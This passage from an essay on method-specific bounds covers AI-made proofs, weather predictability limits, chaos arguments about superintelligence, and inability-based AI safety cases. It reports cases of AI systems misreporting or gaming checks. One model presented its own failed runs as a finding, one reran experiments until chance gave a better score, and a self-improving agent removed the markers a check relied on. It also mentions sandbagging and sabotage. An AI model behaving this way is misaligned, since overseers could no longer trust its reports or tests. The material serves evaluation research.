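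The human-trained network could therefore produce move 37, in the sense that about 10,000 samples from it would probably have included the move. But the network had no way of recognising the move as good. A base model with a high pass@1,024 has a similar problem. Its correct answer is one of a thousand, and a user who can't check answers won't know which. With a checker, even a base model can use its rare successes without further training, as can a model inside a scaffold that lets it search and test.

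### How new are the methods in AI-made proofs?

Most of the models in these experiments were small and are now old. Outsiders can't repeat the comparison for the model behind OpenAI's mathematical results of October 2026, because they would need its base model and an enormous number of attempts from it. But they can read the proofs and ask how much in them was new to mathematics.

Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, did this for 38 of the 372 families of problems in OpenAI's initial release of 722 manuscripts. For each family, an AI system read the proof, picked out up to three devices that made it work, and looked for earlier versions of them in the literature. It then gave one of four grades:

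- **New:** it found no precedent for the device, even if all its parts are classical.
- **New combination:** the ingredients are known, but nobody seems to have put them together or applied them in this way.
- **Incremental:** the device refines a known technique.
- **Unclear:** the comparison did not support a verdict.

Many of the 38 verdicts are mixed. Xie gives no totals, but in the survey's tables, 20 verdicts include the word "combination", 17 use only some form of "new", and one, on computation in fluid flows, is "incremental".

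The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is one of those graded new. The conjecture concerns puzzles in which each rule links two variables, so that the value of either one determines the other. Roughly, the conjecture is that, unless P equals NP, no fast algorithm can distinguish puzzles in which almost all the rules can hold at once from puzzles in which hardly any can. Proofs of this kind need a test that accepts valid encodings of an answer and rejects invalid ones. The model built a test whose noise almost never changes the result for a valid encoding but is detectable in a large class of invalid ones. Xie found no precedent for this test, though its purpose was to let an existing theorem apply unchanged.

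The proof about Thompson's group $F$, a collection of ways to stretch and squeeze an interval, is graded "new use; leaning new". Mathematicians had wanted to know for decades whether $F$ is amenable, which roughly means that it has finite subsets that hardly change when shifted by the group's basic operations. The model's proof that $F$ is not amenable uses a 1983 theorem by Yoav Benyamini and Yaki Sternfeld about balls in infinitely many dimensions. Every continuous map of a finite-dimensional ball into itself leaves some point where it is, but they showed that in infinitely many dimensions a well-behaved map can move every point by at least some fixed distance. The model supposed that $F$ had a finite subset that hardly changed under shifting, and used such a map to label the subset's elements with points of the ball. The averages of certain labels would then have to agree, which the map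 makes impossible.

Xie found this pattern repeatedly. A circuit theorem from 2009 helped with a problem about prime factors, and work on cubic theta functions from 1977 helped with the zeros of the Riemann zeta function. The 9/4 proof counts as a new way of bounding the exponent, although part of it follows a template that Alman and a co-author published earlier in 2026. Xie did not find a new foundational theory on the scale of motives or perfectoid spaces, frameworks that reorganised whole areas of mathematics. This is weak evidence of a limit, because human mathematicians produce such a theory perhaps once in a decade or two, and someone looking for devices inside proofs of existing conjectures is unlikely to come across one.

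At least one of the devices has already been useful elsewhere. Xie used a lemma from the model's proof about three-layer circuits to prove a similar bound for circuits with any fixed number of layers.

The grades are provisional. "New" means that an AI reader found nothing similar, and for some families it relied partly on memory instead of a fresh search. It also found several closely related works that the manuscripts don't cite. In one case, an earlier work appears six times in the summary of the model's reasoning but not in the finished paper. Xie chose the families because their problems were famous, so the sample may not represent the rest. By 8 October, OpenAI was withdrawing a few of the release's 722 manuscripts, according to a *Retraction Watch* report listed in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026).

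### Research work outside mathematics

AI systems look less inventive when they have to do a whole research project. Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* how the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. None of the models met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. In research tasks, they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings.

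*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in an earlier round of the same project, models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot study of other models, it allowed them too few tokens, and 22 per cent of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

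Epoch has also tested invention more directly, on a task relevant to the base-model dispute. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked two models to invent a better way of training language models after the base stage. They compared the results with a method from a recent paper, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper, and each got 3,000 hours of GPU time. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the paper's improvement, after an adjustment for its slower training, apparently by copying older methods. Claude Fable 5 made no real improvement, but it reran nearly identical experiments until one scored better by chance. Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training still fell short of its results, so a lack of ideas was not the only obstacle.

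OpenAI released only a selection of its model's results, while Epoch graded whatever each model submitted. This difference is much like the one between pass@k and pass@1. Bad ideas are also easier to reject in mathematics, because a proof checker can find a faulty step in seconds, while a training experiment takes hours and gives a noisy result. Relying on a first attempt is a much greater disadvantage in training experiments.

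### Is recombination enough?

To break a method-specific bound, a system needs a method that the bound doesn't cover, but that method need not be new. Castryck and Decru broke the cipher SIKE with a theorem from 1997 as their central tool, and the designers' estimate of the cipher's strength failed as completely as it would have against new mathematics. Similarly, the tensor that can beat every record of the laser method had been in print for forty years.

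There are also far more combinations of techniques than anyone has tried. There are about a billion ways to choose three techniques in order from 1,000. Almost all are useless, so a system that recombines techniques needs good judgement about where to look and a reliable way to test what it finds. In mathematics, AI systems now have both, at least some of the time. A forecaster therefore shouldn't trust a method-specific bound merely because AI systems only rearrange what people already know.

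Some bounds hold even when existing methods are recombined. Amanov and colleagues proved a barrier for the new matrix multiplication method that covers every combination of the method's conversions, so rearranging them will never get below 9/4. Whether a bound holds against recombination therefore depends on which ingredients it covers and whether it covers all the ways of combining them.

Recombination also fails when necessary knowledge is missing. Nobody in the 10th century could have invented the air conditioner by recombining known ways of cooling a house, because someone first had to learn by experiment how gases behave when compressed. A mathematician can in principle derive every missing lemma from the axioms, but an AI system studying a material or a disease may need a measurement that nobody has made.

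## Weather: how far ahead can anything forecast?

Some forecasts may need more precise measurements than anyone can make. Meteorologists have argued for more than fifty years that nobody will ever forecast day-to-day weather much more than two weeks ahead, however good instruments and computers become. If they are right, this limit is a fact of nature, and an AI system that invents new methods can't get past it either.

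### Why better measurements may buy less and less time

Weather is chaotic, which means that two almost identical states of the atmosphere develop into completely different weather. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz demonstrated this kind of behaviour in 1963 with a model of only three equations, in which small errors in the starting conditions grow at a roughly steady rate. If an error of size $e_0$ doubles every $T$ days, it reaches the largest error that a user can tolerate, $E$, after

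$$t = T\,\log_2\frac{E}{e_0}$$

days. With a doubling time of 1.5 days, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely adds $1.5 \times \log_2 1000$, or about 15 days. Another thousandfold improvement adds another 15. This is a poor return on better instruments, but it never runs out, so chaos of this kind sets no fixed limit.

In 1969 Lorenz argued that the atmosphere is less predictable than that. Palmer explains the argument in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (2024). Errors in the position and strength of a storm system double about every three days. Errors in its individual clouds double faster, and errors in the small eddies inside the clouds double faster still. The eddies affect the clouds and the clouds affect the storm, so errors spread from small scales to large ones.

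Palmer imagines a forecaster with perfect observations and a computer model that divides the atmosphere into boxes. The model ignores all differences within a box, and its forecasts are accurate for 7 days. Halving the width of the boxes confines the errors to smaller scales. If errors there grow twice as fast, the forecaster gains only 3.5 days. The next halving adds 1.75 days, and the total can never exceed

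$$7\left(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\tfrac18+\dots\right) = 14 \text{ days}.$$

Boxes that start 10 kilometres wide would be about 10 metres wide after ten halvings. All further halvings together would add less than ten minutes to the forecast range. In Lorenz's words, the range "cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error".

The sum is finite only if errors grow sufficiently faster at smaller scales, which depends on how the atmosphere's energy is spread over eddies of different sizes. Suppose the energy at wavenumber $k$ (the number of waves that fit into a given distance) falls as $k^{-p}$. An eddy of size $L$ then turns over in a time proportional to $L^{(3-p)/2}$. If $p = 5/3$, halving the size multiplies this time by 0.63, and the sum is about 2.7 times the first term. If $p = 3$, all the terms are equal and the sum is infinite. Measured values of $p$ are near 3 for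 large weather systems and near 5/3 below about 400 kilometres, so the case for a forecast limit depends on the smaller motions. According to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, the main objection to Lorenz's own model is that he combined an equation for two-dimensional flow with a 5/3 spectrum at the scale of whole weather systems.

### Two weeks, according to simulations

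Nobody can run the real atmosphere twice from slightly different starting points, so estimates of the limit come from simulations. In *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) used the European weather centre's daily forecasting model. They ran it ten times from each of six dates, varying the starting conditions by as much as current measurement errors, and then repeated the runs with variations a tenth as large. They concluded that useful forecasts currently reach about 10 days ahead and that reducing the errors tenfold would extend this by up to 5 days.

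One set of forecast runs began on 24 December 2015, about two weeks before a cold spell in northern Europe. The main forecast missed it. A second run, from almost the same starting conditions, predicted slightly warm weather there and extreme cold over most of the United States, but neither happened. Penn State's *Predictability limit* quotes Zhang as putting the limit at "about two weeks" on average.

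But a gain of five days from a tenfold improvement isn't enough to establish a limit. If errors always doubled every 1.5 days, every tenfold improvement would add five days. Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, provide better evidence because they reduced the starting errors in steps to a thousandth of their current size. In ICON, a conventional model that solves the equations of physics, the forecast range grew steadily at first. Once the errors were below about a tenth of their current size, each further reduction added less, and the range levelled off at 12 to 13 days.

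The exact figure depends on how much error one tolerates, and Selz and Craig could run these simulations only on a grid too coarse to represent individual storm clouds. Hosansky (2019) reports in *Confronting the unpredictable* that Falko Judt, using a different model, put the limit at two to three weeks. A physical argument and broadly consistent simulations support the limit, but there is no proof of it. In 2024 Palmer wrote that nobody knew whether the equations of fluid motion have the property that Lorenz described.

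### Forecasts without physics

AI has already got past a different bound on weather forecasting, which applied only to one method. That method uses no physics. It searches the records for a day that closely resembles today and forecasts whatever happened next. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that this would take about $10^{30}$ years of records. Current AI models make good forecasts after training on about 40 years of records. A neural network can learn how smaller weather patterns develop and apply this in other regions, so it doesn't need a past day that matches today's weather over a whole hemisphere.

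AI models have improved weather forecasts and need far less computing to make them, but their useful forecasts still don't reach close to two weeks ahead. Meteorologists usually call a forecast useful as long as its predicted departures from the seasonal average have a correlation of at least 0.6 with the actual ones. The standard test uses the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, about 5.5 kilometres up. By this measure, Hassanzadeh and colleagues got 9.1 useful days from a model they trained and 9.3 from Huawei's Pangu-Weather. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, note that AI models have beaten the best physics-based models at forecasts up to 10 days ahead, while running 10,000 to 100,000 times as fast. All these ranges are shorter than the proposed two-week limit, so they don't test it.

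### Thirty days, with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, looked for a direct test. They used GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind, and took 732 starting times, two for every day of 2020. For each one they did the following:

1. They started GraphCast from the recorded state of the atmosphere and ran it for two days.
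2. They compared the result with the weather that had actually followed, and calculated how the error would change if each starting value were slightly different.
3. They adjusted the starting values to reduce the error, and repeated this up to 100 times.
4. They lengthened the run in steps and adjusted the values again, until the run covered 14 days. For 61 of the starting times they went on to 32 days, calculating with more decimal places.

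The adjustments reduced the error at ten days by 86 per cent on average and by at least 77 per cent in every case. After the 32-day procedure, GraphCast's runs stayed above the 0.6 threshold for 27.5 days. The changes to the starting values were about as large as the normal uncertainty in such records.

Nobody could have made these forecasts in 2020, because the second step requires data on the weather that followed. But Vonich and Hakim did find a plausible starting point from which GraphCast follows the real weather for a month. They argue that if small errors ruined every forecast within two weeks, no such starting point should exist, so large-scale weather may be predictable for at least a month.

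This doesn't necessarily follow, as a simple chaotic system shows. We start with a number between 0 and 1 and write "heads" if it is at least a half and "tails" otherwise. Then we double it, drop the whole part, and repeat. Starting from 0.5625, we get 0.5625, 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5, which gives heads, tails, tails, heads. For any thirty tosses of a real coin, some starting number reproduces them, because its binary digits can encode the results. But we can only identify that number after tossing the coin, so its existence doesn't make coins predictable.

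GraphCast has about ten million adjustable starting values, and small differences between its runs double about once a day, so tiny adjustments could encode some of the later weather in the same way. Vonich and Hakim did need finer adjustments for longer runs, so they used more decimal places. The comparison with coins is inexact because the starting conditions contain only 1.6 per cent as many numbers as the 32 days of weather they had to match, and because GraphCast can't produce just any sequence of weather. Nobody has worked out how much of the result comes from this kind of encoding.

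The runs that Vonich and Hakim adjusted using 14 days of weather also stayed better than ordinary forecasts until about day 30. The improvement after day 14 adds little independent evidence, because a run that closely matches the real atmosphere on day 14 is in much the same position as a new forecast started that day.

Some of the adjustments also made up for GraphCast's own faults. If they had only corrected mistakes in the weather records, they should have helped other models about as much. At four days, they reduced GraphCast's error by 62 per cent but Pangu-Weather's by only 21 per cent. (Pangu-Weather could use only part of the adjusted data, which explains some of the difference.)

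In a follow-up study, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) kept the recorded starting conditions and adjusted GraphCast's internal weights instead, again with hindsight. This reduced the error by a similar amount. They then adjusted both together, but accepted a change to the starting conditions only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. The gap between the two models' average improvements narrowed from 64 to 10 per cent, and GraphCast did about as well as before. Starting conditions that help two models are more likely to be closer to the truth, but finding them this way also requires knowing the later weather.

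### Models without a butterfly effect

Another objection is that GraphCast may not reproduce the rapid growth of small differences that is supposed to cause the limit. Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, found this problem in Pangu-Weather. They ran Pangu-Weather and ICON from starting conditions that differed by only a thousandth of current measurement error. The differences grew extremely fast in ICON during the first hours. After three days, a measure based on the square of the wind differences was about 100,000 times as large in ICON as in Pangu-Weather. A researcher who relied on Pangu-Weather would conclude that forecasts have no limit.

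Selz and Craig (2026) tested six AI models, including GraphCast, and none reproduced the fast growth of small differences in a physically consistent way. Differences did grow quickly in some models, but mainly because of numerical noise. In two models, the fast growth disappeared when the models ran on ordinary processors instead of graphics chips. Chen and colleagues found that newer models, designed to produce a range of possible forecasts, also have trouble reproducing the rapid early growth. Both groups used simulations starting on the same day in June 2021, so the details might differ in other weather.

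Vonich and Hakim reply that their adjusted runs followed the real atmosphere, not just another run of GraphCast. They suggest that small-scale errors may have little effect on large-scale weather. If so, a model that lacks the fast growth of those errors would not be missing anything important.

Experiments by Hassanzadeh and colleagues weaken this reply. They used a simplified system with 8 slow variables for large-scale weather and 256 fast ones for small-scale processes, in which tiny errors grow fast and spread to the slow variables. A neural network trained only on widely spaced values of the slow variables did not reproduce this fast growth, yet it forecast those variables about seven times as well as a network trained on complete data. The same trade-off appeared in Pangu-Weather. The version that forecasts in one-hour steps showed error growth more like ICON's, but its forecasts were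 useful for only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 days for the version with 24-hour steps.

An AI model can therefore forecast well while misrepresenting how errors grow, so its own behaviour is a poor guide to the limit. The two-week limit remains unproven, because the simulations behind it could also be wrong about how strongly small scales affect large ones. A forecast issued in advance that stayed useful well beyond two weeks would be a real test. Selz and Craig estimate that the growth of small-scale errors becomes the main obstacle only when errors in the starting conditions fall to 10 or 20 per cent of their current size, so forecasters can improve until then without reaching the limit.

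### Pinball and superintelligence

If nature limits prediction, the limit applies to any intelligence. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), an essay published by the research group AI Impacts, uses this point to argue against the assumption that a superintelligence would have practically unlimited power. The essay assumes that a superintelligence could have any amount of intelligence, computing power and memory, but would have to obey the laws of physics.

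Their example is pinball, in which a steel ball bounces between round bumpers. Heninger (2023) calculates that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold with each bounce. An uncertainty the size of an atom, about $10^{-10}$ metres, becomes

$$10^{-10} \times 5^{12} \approx 0.024 \text{ metres}$$

after 12 bounces, which is about the size of a bumper. Better instruments would help only a little. For an 80-gram ball, quantum mechanics limits the useful precision over a second of motion to roughly $3 \times 10^{-17}$ metres. That is millions of times finer than an atom, but it would add only about nine bounces.

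This is a strong bound on predicting the whole game from the launch. It rests on physical law and on an error growth rate calculated from how the ball bounces, and no cleverer method of prediction would remove it. But a pinball player has flippers and can watch the ball. A player who knows the ball's current position to within about 0.04 millimetres can predict its position four bounces later to within a bumper's width. The player can then look again and correct before the error grows over twelve bounces. Players can also keep the ball away from the bumpers. In the online discussion of *You can't predict a game of pinball*, one reader replied that control usually means avoiding such situations.

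Kaj Sotala had reached a similar view in *How feasible is the rapid development of artificial superintelligence?* (2017). He accepted that prediction has limits, but concluded that AI could still improve substantially on human thinking, especially in mental simulation and pattern recognition. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* also accepts these limits, but argues that they would not stop a superintelligence from outsmarting humanity. People can't predict the future any better than such a system could, so the limits would not protect them from it.

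A planner can also choose plans that don't depend on the unpredictable part. In a discussion of *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, a reader argued that users of an AI system that only answers questions would ask it for plans that work without predicting unpredictable things. For example, someone who has to set the date of an outdoor wedding a month ahead can't find out whether it will rain, but can rent a tent.

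Sensitive dependence can help an agent steer a system, because small pushes have large effects. In the 1980s, NASA redirected a solar-wind probe to a comet with small engine burns and five passes by the Moon. This worked because engineers could calculate where each push would lead. An agent steering the weather would need to make the same kind of calculation, so the forecasting limit would also restrict how far ahead it could plan each push.

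The argument from chaos is stronger against plans that nobody can correct along the way. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) discusses stories in which an AI system confined to a box makes a remark that slightly changes someone's tone of voice in their next conversation, setting off a long chain of events that the system had planned but no human could understand. AI Impacts argues that some things about human brains are too chaotic for any intelligence to predict reliably. If so, a system that could make only one remark probably couldn't plan such a chain. A system that could keep talking to people and see how they reacted would not need to plan the whole chain in advance.

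## Tests that conclude an AI system cannot do something

An AI company that argues its new model can't help anyone attack a power grid is making what safety researchers call an inability argument. The main evidence is usually that the model failed a test, rather than a physical argument like the one behind the two-week limit on weather forecasts. Inability is one of four arguments for a system's safety in *Safety Cases* (2024). The other three are that control measures would prevent a catastrophe, that the system behaves well even though it could cause serious harm, and that credible AI advisers judge it safe.

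Inability is the simplest of the four, and companies have relied on it heavily. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, says that the company's confidence that its models were safe to release had until then been based on the models' limitations.

### The steps of the argument

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked out an inability argument for cyberattacks. In simplified form, with notes on where existing methods enter, it looks like this:

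- **Conclusion:** releasing the model creates no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks.
  - **Known kinds of attack.** Experts list the easiest ways the model could enable serious harm, such as helping a technical non-expert find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. *The list comes from earlier research and expert opinion.*
    - **Test tasks.** The developer picks tasks that stand in for each kind of harm, such as capture-the-flag exercises, in which players break into a practice system. *People design these tasks around techniques they know.*
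      - **Results.** The model does not bring the non-expert up to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. *The testers use the prompts, tools and scaffolds that exist at the time.*
  - **New kinds of attack.** Nobody can list these in advance, so the developer watches for them after release and revises the argument if any appear.

The experts list only the easiest attacks because a model that can't help with those probably can't help with harder ones. This assumes that tasks that are easier for people are also easier for models. That assumption is unreliable, because AI systems have settled famous conjectures while struggling with a research group's ordinary projects.

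The results also support less than the argument needs. Let $s(e)$ be the model's score when someone uses elicitation method $e$, meaning a particular combination of prompts, tools, fine-tuning and effort, and let $\theta$ be the score that would signal danger. The test shows that

$$\max_{e\,\in\,\text{methods tried}} s(e) < \theta,$$

but the conclusion requires the same for every method that anyone will use while the model is available. The best score in a test is therefore a lower bound on the model's ability, just as the best option on any list is a lower bound on what is possible. OpenAI accepts this and treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

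### Higher scores from the same weights

A model's score can rise a lot after training. Allowing more tries is enough to raise it, as with pass@k, which counts a task as solved if any of k tries succeeds. An attacker can benefit from extra tries because they can run each attempted attack to see whether it works. A tester who allowed only one try might therefore underestimate what an attacker could do with the model.

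*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews the improvements of this kind that existed at the time and sorts them into five types: tool use, prompting methods, scaffolding, ways of choosing among several solutions, and ways of generating data for further training. To compare them, it estimates each one's compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which the original training compute would have had to increase to produce the same improvement.

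For example, suppose every tenfold increase in training compute adds 10 points to a model's score on some test. A tool that adds 7 points then has a compute-equivalent gain of $10^{0.7}$, or about 5, and one that adds 13 points has a gain of about 20. Most of the improvements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training.

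These estimates came from published results, not new experiments, and a gain on one test may not carry over to another. Gains may also overlap. Two fivefold gains would combine into a 25-fold gain if they were independent, but a much smaller one if both corrected the same mistakes.

The figures matter because early safety policies scheduled tests by growth in training compute. In 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to retest after every sixfold increase in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. A single typical improvement would have been equivalent to nearly that large an increase. Google DeepMind partly allowed for this by also planning to retest after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

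### The Darwin Gödel Machine

People devised the improvements in that survey, but an AI system can also look for them. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are almost never available in practice. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a version that tests each change instead of proving anything about it. The system starts with one simple coding agent, a language model with a scaffold that lets it run commands and edit files, and repeats four steps:

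1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. A language model reads the records of the parent's failed tasks and proposes a change to its scaffold.
3. The parent makes the change in a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks. It adds the agent to the archive if it works and can still edit code, and otherwise discards it.

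The archive also keeps mediocre agents, because a change that gains nothing now may make a later improvement possible. The first agent solved 20 per cent of the tasks from SWE-bench, a test that uses real faults in public software. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The language model's weights stayed the same throughout. The useful changes were ordinary, such as viewing only part of a file, replacing a single passage instead of the whole file, and producing several solutions and choosing among them.

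The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000. Its best agent did about as well as the best hand-designed open-source agent, so a tester using the hand-designed agent would not have underestimated the model by much. A tester using only the simple starting agent would have reported less than half of what the model could do.

Part of the gain may be luck, since the system picked the best of many agents by their scores on the same kind of tasks used to measure its progress. But the improved scaffold also raised the scores of other language models, which luck would not explain. The search can also exploit a flawed measure, as Layzell's search for an oscillator did. A separate experiment aimed to stop agents from falsely reporting that they had used a tool, and one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the check relied on.

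The agents could not change the search itself, including the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. Later systems relax this restriction. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that a successor called Hyperagents can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself, and that this improved performance in several domains. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes two other approaches. The Huxley-Gödel Machine scores an agent by how well all its descendants perform, since a weak agent can have strong descendants. Live-SWE-Agent has no separate search phase and builds new tools for itself while it works on a software problem.

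Live-SWE-Agent poses a particular problem for testers because it changes the scaffold they chose at the start. A capability bound that assumes a particular scaffold would hold only if the agent were prevented from improving it, and an attacker has no reason to prevent that.

### What $10,000 will buy

Testers also have to decide how much to spend. Any limit they choose gets weaker as AI becomes cheaper. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate, between 5-fold and 10-fold. A run that costs $10,000 today would then cost:

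| Yearly fall in cost | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | $2,000 | $400 |
| 10-fold | $1,000 | $100 |
| 13-fold | $769 | $59 |

Suppose a developer finds that an attacker with $10,000 can afford one run, which has a 1 per cent chance of producing a working attack. If the price of a run falls 13-fold each year, the same $10,000 buys 169 runs after two years. If the runs are independent and the attacker can recognise a success, the chance of at least one success is then 82 per cent, although each run still has only a 1 per cent chance.

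More generally, if a task costs $F$ times what an attacker can afford and costs fall by a factor of $r$ each year, the attacker can afford it after

$$t = \frac{\log F}{\log r}$$

years. A task that costs $1 million is out of reach for someone with $10,000 by a factor of 100. That lasts about 21 months if costs fall 13-fold a year, and nearly three years if they fall 5-fold.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes cost in its threshold for automated AI research. One way for Anthropic's models to reach it is to be able to replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, defined as within a factor of five. A system that could do the work today, but at 50 times what the people cost, would reach the threshold if its cost fell tenfold. At Epoch's rate, that would take about 11 months.

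The rates vary a lot between tasks. Epoch AI had earlier found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. *The Price of Progress* cites another analysis in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test but only 3.2-fold on a harder one. All these figures describe scores that some model has already reached, so nobody can use them to predict when a model will first do something that none can do at any price. Part of the fall also comes from newer models that need less computing. The weights that a developer tested don't become 13 times cheaper to run each year, so a bound on one model lasts longer than a bound on what $10,000 of AI can do.

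### How three companies allow for better methods

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each have a published policy for deciding whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability. They differ in how they allow for methods that appear after the test:

| | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Google, version 3.1 (April 2026) | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort in testing | Best current scaffolds, highest settings, almost no refusals | Scaffolds and computing suited to each scenario | Not specified in advance |
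| Buffer below the threshold | None of a stated size | Alert thresholds, which can move | None of a stated size |
| Reasons to test or report again | New frontier models, major changes in access or features, better elicitation | New abilities or better performance that could undermine the earlier conclusion | Every three to six months, and for significantly more capable models |

OpenAI has the most detailed rules on elicitation. It tries to match what a determined attacker could get out of the model, using "the best presently-available scaffolds" and a version of the model that rarely refuses. If it plans to release the weights, it also fine-tunes the model for the test, because attackers could do the same. The tests can only use scaffolds that already exist, so OpenAI watches for new techniques and reassesses its evaluations "as needed".

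Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is the only one of the three with an explicit buffer. It sets an alert threshold below each critical level to warn Google that a model may reach that level before the next full assessment. If progress is too fast for the buffer, Google can test more often or adjust the threshold. Google can also adjust the threshold after a model has passed it, if it judges that the model is still far from the critical level. This makes sense if the threshold was too sensitive, but a buffer that can be moved after a model has entered it protects less than a fixed one, such as the margin in bits that cryptographers state before anyone attacks a cipher.

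An early version of Anthropic's policy called for a buffer equal to a sixfold increase in scale. In October 2024, the company reported that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish such a buffer, and that its techniques could not give "confident buffer predictions". In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) records that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing or choosing the best of several answers. It judged the risk of a serious underestimate to be low. It also lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six to avoid rushed, lower-quality elicitation.

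Anthropic's current policy no longer specifies which tests will decide whether a model has reached a threshold, because the company thinks AI is changing too fast for that. Instead, Anthropic publishes regular reports that analyse the evidence and argue for a conclusion. This lets it use new methods immediately. But outsiders can't say beforehand what result would count against the company, and Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree about what good risk assessment is.

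Google avoids much of the elicitation problem when it tests whether its models can speed up AI research. It doesn't expect anyone else to work harder than it does at using the models for this, so its own progress is fairly direct evidence of what they can do. Nobody can assume the same about cyberattacks, because attackers may put far more effort into elicitation than testers do.

### A rating that changed within a month

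OpenAI's ratings for hacking show how quickly an inability argument can stop holding. A model reaches Critical, the higher of the company's two thresholds, if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. Every model up to GPT-5.6 Sol had stayed below Critical. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could no longer rule out that its next model, Astra, would reach the threshold. On 1 September, the company concluded that Astra had reached it.

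OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs code from web pages. During this test, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. The designers had meant to test the use of known flaws, but Astra could use any flaw in the software. In separate expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

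In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical threshold. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) announced a revision on 18 August, but OpenAI still used the 2025 thresholds when it rated Astra two weeks later.

### How long a test result stays useful

This episode also supports the main defence of such tests, because OpenAI's evaluations produced a warning before Astra's release. A developer can make a sound claim such as "with these weights, the best scaffolds of July and $10,000 per attempt, the model did not reach the apprentice's level". Better scaffolds in December won't make that claim false, but they will make it a poor guide to what the model can do by then. If the developer can withdraw the model or restrict access to it, a bound that holds for a few months may be enough for its decision.

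*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) points out that engineers in older industries also maintain a safety case from early development until they shut the system down. The safety case template by Goemans and colleagues likewise requires a plan for monitoring new threats and revising the argument, and evidence that the developer would respond effectively. Goemans and colleagues noted in 2024 that no language model's release had yet led to a new kind of cyberattack.

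A developer can also set the test budget to allow for costs falling before the next test. If costs fall 13-fold a year and the next test is six months away, the budget should be about $\sqrt{13}$, or 3.6, times what the developer expects an attacker to spend. For three months, a factor of 1.9 is enough. This margin covers only the fall in price. A new scaffold could be worth much more, and nobody has a reliable way to estimate how much in advance. The Darwin Gödel Machine suggests a partial remedy, which is to let an AI system search for better scaffolds as part of the test. The search would cost little compared with training a frontier model, but it would miss improvements that depend on later ideas or better search methods.

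Open weights weaken the defence much more. Once people have copied a model's weights, the developer can't take the model offline if retesting reveals a new danger. The original bound then has to hold against every scaffold and fine-tuning method that appears while copies exist. Many people could afford to look for a method that breaks it, since fine-tuning typically costs less than 1 per cent as much as training. Goemans and colleagues accept that a safety case for such a model needs more foresight, but nobody can list methods that don't exist yet.

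Any of these tests can also underestimate a model that underperforms on purpose. In that case, OpenAI's policy calls for better elicitation or a conservative upper estimate of the model's ability.

As models approach a capability threshold, it becomes harder to show that they are below it, even at the time of the test. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating AI research, but said that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that doing so required more subjective judgement than it would like. Anthropic therefore no longer relied on the model's inability alone, and published a separate report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work.

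## Forecasts of AI progress that hold methods fixed

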